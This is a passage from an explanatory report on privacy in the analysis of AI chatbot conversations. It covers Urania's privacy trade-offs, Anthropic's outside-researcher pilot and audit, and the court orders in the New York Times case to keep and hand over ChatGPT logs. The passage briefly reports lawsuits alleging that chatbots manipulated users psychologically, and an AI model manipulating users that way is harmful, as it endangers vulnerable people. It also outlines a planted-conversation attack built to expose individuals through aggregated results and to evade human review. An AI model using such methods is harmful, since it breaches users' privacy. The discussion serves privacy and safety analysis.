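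Urania's privacy protections make its results less detailed. Liu and colleagues compared its topics with those found by a simplified, non-private version of Clio on a public dataset. Urania produced about 3,700 groups covering 72% of those topics at the loosest privacy setting, and about 300 groups covering 8% at the strictest. A small tightening from the loosest setting removed only 11% of the groups but cut topic coverage by more than a third. The researchers couldn't tell which topics had disappeared, so a safety team would have to worry that rare harms were among them.

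Even the strictest setting gives a fairly weak formal guarantee. The privacy budgets for its separate steps add up to an ε of about 5, which would allow one chat to make a result nearly 150 times as likely. For the loosest setting, the total is about 17 and the limit is 24 million times as likely. These are worst cases, and noise can help in practice even when the formal limit is weak. When Annamalai and colleagues attacked a version of Urania running on Claude models with an ε of 25, only 48% of the attacker's confident answers were correct, compared with 100% for Clio.

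Urania's guarantee also covers each conversation separately, so a person who discusses the same illness in twenty chats gets much weaker protection. Google still considers the method practical enough to use. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026), a Google study of AI image tools, describes using Urania to analyse users' text prompts.

### The 2026 pilot with outside researchers

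In August 2026, Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* reported the results of a pilot in which outside researchers designed their own studies. The partners were a lab at Stanford University, a lab at the University of Oxford, and METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. Each partner studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Anthropic ran the analysis and gave the partners only aggregated results.

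The researchers were free to publish findings that embarrassed Anthropic. The company could review their work only for privacy, accuracy, confidential information and material that might help people break its rules. The Stanford team found that in over half of the conversations, people delegated consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Public chat datasets contain more casual use, so they would be a poor way to establish this.

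Anthropic also commissioned a privacy audit. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), a team at Imperial College London had two weeks to identify users from the results, with $1,000 of Claude credits and the offer of more. The team identified nobody, but it linked one group to a popular open-source software project because the group's description included distinctive wording from the software. Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per group.

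The auditors worked from finished results, so they could not test an attack that used planted conversations. Anthropic considered that attack and judged it impractical because an outsider would not know the research question or the sampling dates until afterwards. The planted conversations would also have to be picked in random sampling, form a large enough group, and get past both automated and human review.

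Annamalai and colleagues reply that the pilot weakens this defence. An outside researcher, or an acquaintance of one, could know a study's design in advance, and an attacker could read the published results. Privacy would then depend mainly on how hard it is to plant enough conversations, perhaps millions, which they say malicious actors already do routinely. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) supports part of this, describing industrial-scale campaigns to copy Claude's abilities, often run through networks of fraudulent accounts. Human review may not catch the attack either, since Annamalai and colleagues also built a disguised version whose descriptions seemed to be about an innocuous topic.

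Their reply is persuasive about volume, but random sampling also protects a particular person, whose chat may not be sampled. If a study sampled 250,000 of 100 million conversations, for example, the target's chat would have a 1 in 400 chance of being included, and planting more chats wouldn't raise that chance. An attacker after one person's diagnosis would nearly always fail. Someone willing to expose anybody would have better odds, though Annamalai and colleagues did not test such an attack. An audit that allowed planted conversations would provide stronger evidence than this argument.

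### Whether users could decline

Anthropic drew METR's sample of Claude Code conversations from consumer users who had "opted in" to the use of their data for improving its models. Some of these users may have just left the setting on, since it was on by default in the 2025 pop-up. The appendix lists the subscription plans for the Stanford and Oxford samples but no opt-in requirement.

Those samples therefore probably included people who had switched training off. Anthropic's use of Clio has never depended on users' permission to train on their chats. In 2024, when Anthropic did not train on users' chats by default, it analysed a million Free and Pro conversations with Clio. The help page about Clio offers no way to opt out. The "study participation" entry in Anthropic's July 2026 policy summary covers people who choose to join a study, survey or interview, not those whose chats are sampled.

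Wheeler notes that the legitimate interest Anthropic cites in its 2025 terms is ensuring that AI has a positive impact on society. European users have a right to object, but it is much harder to use than a switch.

Anthropic could feasibly let users opt out of the research analysis. It already runs the research and safety versions under different rules, so opting out of research would not let abusers escape the safety version. The main drawback would be the kind of bias that OpenAI's exclusions may already cause.

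### What the researchers could not see

The pilot's privacy rules made mistakes hard to catch. A researcher using Clio writes a question, Claude answers it for every conversation, and the researcher sees only the resulting categories. If the question is poorly worded, the categories can misrepresent the conversations, and nobody can read the conversations to check.

The partners first tried their questions on WildChat, where they could check the answers against the conversations. Some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on real Claude traffic. Anthropic removed all results for one Oxford question because it strongly suspected that the wording had misled Claude.

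Questions about safety are especially likely to produce false findings. If a researcher asks what Claude did wrong in each conversation, Claude will find a fault even where there is none. Clio's prompts also favour descriptions that clearly name harmful behaviour, so Clio may describe ordinary legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice". Anthropic warns researchers not to use these descriptions to estimate how common a harm is, and recommends multiple-choice questions with a "nothing notable" option instead.

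In 2024, staff read 200 conversations and found that 96% of Clio's summaries of what people asked for were accurate. But nobody validated Claude's judgements of its own behaviour or of users' emotions, which some of the pilot's questions required. Anthropic could check those judgements by asking volunteers to let researchers read a small sample of their chats, which would need far fewer volunteers than basing a whole study on volunteers.

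Aggregated analysis is poorly suited to studying rare behaviour. In its election analysis, Anthropic reported that about 0.002% of conversations broke its election rules, or roughly five in a sample of 250,000. Five cases are enough to suggest that the problem is uncommon, but too few to show whether it is growing or what kinds of abuse it includes. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse. In a research run, such a conversation would either be absorbed into a larger group or discarded with a small one. Even the safety version looks for patterns across conversations, so Anthropic also needs classifiers that examine each chat separately.

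## The court orders to keep and hand over ChatGPT logs

In December 2023, the New York Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft for using Times articles to build AI models without permission. Other newspapers and a group of authors brought similar claims, and a federal court in Manhattan handles the cases together. The judges first ordered OpenAI to keep chats it would normally have deleted, and later ordered it to give the plaintiffs millions of stored conversations.

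The courts issued the orders to gather evidence about copyright, which had nothing to do with safety research. But the orders show that a court can override a company's promises to delete chats or to use them only for certain purposes. A court could also demand chats stored for a safety study.

### The order to keep deleted chats

In January 2025, the news organisations complained that OpenAI was deleting some ChatGPT conversations during the lawsuit. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who manages the exchange of evidence, at first refused to make OpenAI keep everything. She asked whether OpenAI could instead set aside the chats that users wanted deleted, or anonymise them. OpenAI objected that users had chosen deletion and that privacy laws in many countries provide for it.

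By May, OpenAI had not said whether it would set the chats aside without a court order. On 13 May, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), Wang ordered the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The order covered Temporary Chats and applied even where a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it.

The order affected people on the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and most API customers, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu, or API customers with a Zero Data Retention agreement, under which OpenAI never stores the chats.

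Wang explained in June that the court needed to know whether the deleted chats differed materially from the ones OpenAI kept. If they did, OpenAI might have destroyed evidence. OpenAI's safety forecasts leave a similar question open, which is whether the chats of users who switched training off differ from other users' chats. A court can order a company to keep the missing data so that the two sets can be compared, but researchers can't make that comparison if they respect the setting.

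### Why the objections failed

OpenAI said the order relied on speculation about what the chats might contain and broke its privacy commitments to users. It appealed to District Judge Sidney Stein, who presides over the litigation, and lost on 26 June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reported that Stein thought it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were infringing copyright. That may be true of only a few users, and many others presumably delete chats about an illness or a marriage, but even a few would be enough for evidence to be lost. According to the technology site Dataconomy, Stein also rejected OpenAI's arguments about engineering difficulties and European law, noting that the company's terms of service allow it to keep data for legal reasons.

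Two attempts to intervene on behalf of users also failed. Wang rejected the first, filed for a company, because the company had no lawyer. The second came from Aidan Hunt, who sometimes gave ChatGPT sensitive personal and commercial information. According to the news report *Judge denies creating "mass surveillance program" harming all ChatGPT users*, he complained that nobody had warned users that their deleted chats were being kept.

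Hunt called the order a "nationwide mass surveillance program". Wang answered that the order only required a private company to keep certain data for the limited purposes of a lawsuit, and that courts are not law enforcement agencies. She also found that Hunt had not set out a legal claim and that users' privacy rights were a side issue in a copyright case.

Some of her other reasons are less convincing. She declined to find that Hunt had acted in time, partly because the plaintiffs had raised the deletions in a February letter to the court, but few ChatGPT users follow the filings in a copyright case. She also dismissed as unsupported his prediction that the court would later order OpenAI to hand over the preserved chats, but less than five months later she ordered it to hand over 20 million conversations. Hunt had good reason to worry, although his prediction was not exactly right, because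 those conversations came from chats OpenAI had retained anyway.

Corynne McSherry, legal director of the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, said the order and the precedent it set for other lawsuits posed "genuine risks to user privacy," according to Briefly's *Judge denies creating "mass surveillance program" harming all ChatGPT users*.

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), entered on 9 October after OpenAI and the news organisations reached an agreement, ended OpenAI's general duty to preserve chats as of 26 September. OpenAI no longer had to keep already preserved chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom, but it had to keep the rest. It also agreed to keep saving chats from accounts linked to about 90 websites,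 mostly news sites, that the plaintiffs had named.

In October 2025, OpenAI said the remaining chats dated from April to September of that year. Only a small legal and security team could open them, and only to meet legal obligations. The order therefore gave OpenAI's safety researchers no extra data, but people who had deleted chats that summer could not get them removed.

### The 20 million conversations

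The second dispute began when the plaintiffs sought chats in which ChatGPT had reproduced their work. OpenAI stores tens of billions of conversations in compressed form and said it could not search them without decompressing them all, so the two sides agreed on a sample. The news organisations first proposed 1.4 billion conversations, then asked for 120 million, and then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million with identifying details removed.

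In October 2025, the plaintiffs asked for the whole sample of 20 million conversations. OpenAI replied that it had never agreed to that and offered to search the sample for chats related to their work. The news organisations and their expert had estimated that such chats made up 0.001% to 0.006% of the sample, or 200 to 1,200 conversations.

Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million logs on 7 November. According to the legal news service Law360, she said OpenAI had not shown why existing court orders and its own "exhaustive de-identification" did not protect users adequately. She also cited a case in which Anthropic had to produce five million records. OpenAI objected that Anthropic had volunteered those records, but in early December she refused to reconsider because she found no new facts that justified doing so, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of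 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025).

In American civil cases, each side can demand evidence that is relevant and proportionate to the needs of the case. Wang considered the chats that copied articles to be relevant to the plaintiffs' claims, and all the others to be relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence. Fair use allows some copying without permission, depending partly on whether the copying harms the market for the original. OpenAI argues in part that people mostly use ChatGPT for things unrelated to the plaintiffs' works, and ordinary chats can help show whether that is true.

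OpenAI told the court that nobody would make Google hand over millions of irrelevant Gmail messages. The comparison is weak because OpenAI's own defence relied partly on how people ordinarily use ChatGPT, which made ordinary conversations relevant.

On proportionality, Wang accepted that users' privacy concerns were sincere but thought three safeguards met them. The sample was a tiny fraction of the stored chats, OpenAI was removing identifying details, and a protective order restricted what the recipients could do with the data. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* (2025), only the newspapers' lawyers and expert analysts would see the data, and they could not disclose it without permission or use it commercially. OpenAI pointed out that the sample's small size did not reassure the people in it. The technology blog Techdirt complained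 in *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* that nobody had asked or notified those people.

Stein upheld the orders on 5 January 2026, writing that Wang had "adequately balanced" privacy against relevance, as quoted in ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. A district judge overturns this kind of ruling only if it is clearly wrong or contrary to law, so Stein did not have to decide whether he would have balanced them the same way.

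OpenAI relied mainly on *SEC v. Rajaratnam*, a 2010 decision in which an appeals court faulted a judge for ordering the disclosure of thousands of wiretapped conversations without limiting it to relevant ones. According to the law blog Data Privacy and Security Insider, Stein thought the privacy interests in that case were much stronger because the wiretaps were secret and possibly illegal, whereas ChatGPT users had given OpenAI their data voluntarily. Under Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, however, passing the data from OpenAI to a newspaper's lawyers could breach users' privacy even though they had shared it with OpenAI voluntarily.

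Stein held that Wang could reject OpenAI's offer to search the logs itself, because no authority required her to choose the least burdensome method or explain why she had rejected an alternative. The offer looks workable. OpenAI would have matched text to find copied passages and used classifiers to measure everything else people did with ChatGPT. The parties already used both methods elsewhere in the case, and Wang had told them to use classifiers for API logs to protect privacy. But the plaintiffs would have had to trust their opponent's search. Data Privacy and Security Insider notes that a party that controls the tools also controls what the other side can check. An independent expert could perhaps have run the searches and exposed far fewer chats.

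### Larger demands in 2026

OpenAI handed over the 20 million conversations. OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that it set access controls designed to stop the Times from copying or printing chats that aren't directly relevant.

The day after Stein's ruling, Belanger (2026) reported in *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs* that the news organisations were also seeking sanctions and potentially millions of deleted chats. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that on 9 March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected books and articles. Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026), in *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases*, described these conversations as recently discovered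 and anonymous, and said the parties had yet to discuss privacy safeguards for them. Together, the two orders cover 108 million conversations, close to the 120 million that OpenAI had resisted handing over in 2025.

On 9 July, the news organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI, alleging that it had hidden and destroyed evidence (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). They accused it of deleting chat logs and concealing for two years that it had tools to search ChatGPT's outputs for their content (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). If these allegations are true, OpenAI misled the plaintiffs about why they needed a sample, and the plaintiffs were right not to rely on its searches. As of 2 November, the main copyright question was still awaiting a ruling on summary judgment, which would decide it without a trial (Rijo,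 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

### OpenAI's case against de-identification

In a court filing of 10 December 2025, OpenAI argued that removing names doesn't make chats safe to share. Its process for removing identifying details was not designed to remove private information that doesn't directly identify anyone, such as medical details, finances, confidential source code or a trading strategy. Someone might also identify the user from what remains. In 2006, AOL released the search queries of 650,000 people without their names, and two New York Times reporters identified one of them.

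OpenAI also accused the court of a double standard. The Times had so far avoided handing over its own logs from ChatExplorer, a tool its staff used with OpenAI's models, by arguing that they contained similar private information and were covered by the legal privilege that protects reporters' work. A journalist with an ordinary ChatGPT account might have the same claim to protection but would have had no chance to raise it.

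Yet OpenAI relies on de-identified chats for its own research. It told the court that it always de-identifies customers' conversations before analysing their content, citing a study of a million messages that none of the researchers could read. Its safety forecasts also used de-identified chats. Critics can reasonably ask why de-identification would not also be enough protection for chats handed to the Times.

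OpenAI's safety study differs from the court order partly because OpenAI already has the original chats. When its software analyses a cleaned copy, no outsider learns anything, whereas the court's order gave the chats to opposing lawyers and experts who could read them. The purposes differ too. OpenAI can at least say that the people in its safety study had left on a setting about improving its models, but no such setting covered the use of their chats in the Times's lawsuit against OpenAI.

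However, the controls were probably tighter in the lawsuit, because a judge can penalise a lawyer who misuses the chats, while OpenAI mostly polices its own researchers. Ryan Kriger, a University of Vermont lecturer and former privacy attorney at the Federal Trade Commission, told Bloomberg Law he couldn't imagine the lawyers trying to re-identify anyone. Some of OpenAI's own work also involves people reading chats. Contractors in Project Lily read real chats without usernames, but the chats could still contain the kind of private detail OpenAI described to the court.

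OpenAI's argument in court is hard to reconcile with how it treats users. If a chat is still private after OpenAI removes the user's name, then removing the name is a poor reason to deny the user a say in research or the ability to delete the chat later. OpenAI did not contradict itself about the facts, though, since it also warns that its published de-identification tool doesn't make data anonymous.

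### Whether to keep the chats at all

A company cannot hand over data it never stored. "If they really cared about privacy, they wouldn't be collecting all this data," Kriger said of OpenAI. He was appealing to data minimisation, the principle that a company should collect only the personal data it needs and keep it no longer than necessary.

OpenAI had promised to delete chats within 30 days, but it had to stop when Wang issued the preservation order. The order didn't affect Zero Data Retention customers, because OpenAI had no stored chats of theirs to preserve. Short retention still limits how many old chats a court can reach, but a company has to adopt it before it reasonably expects a lawsuit, because from then on it must suspend routine deletion of relevant records.

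Kriger's remark is a little unfair to OpenAI, because many users want a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations. Stored chats can also help people who have been harmed. By November 2025, at least half a dozen lawsuits alleged that OpenAI's models were psychologically manipulative, and Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, told Bloomberg Law that he "absolutely" expected similar demands for chats in such cases. A family that blames a chatbot's advice for a death needs the conversation to prove it. A regulator investigating the same failure would need it too, as would a safety team measuring how often the model gives such advice. If the company had kept nothing, they would have to rely on whatever the user had saved.
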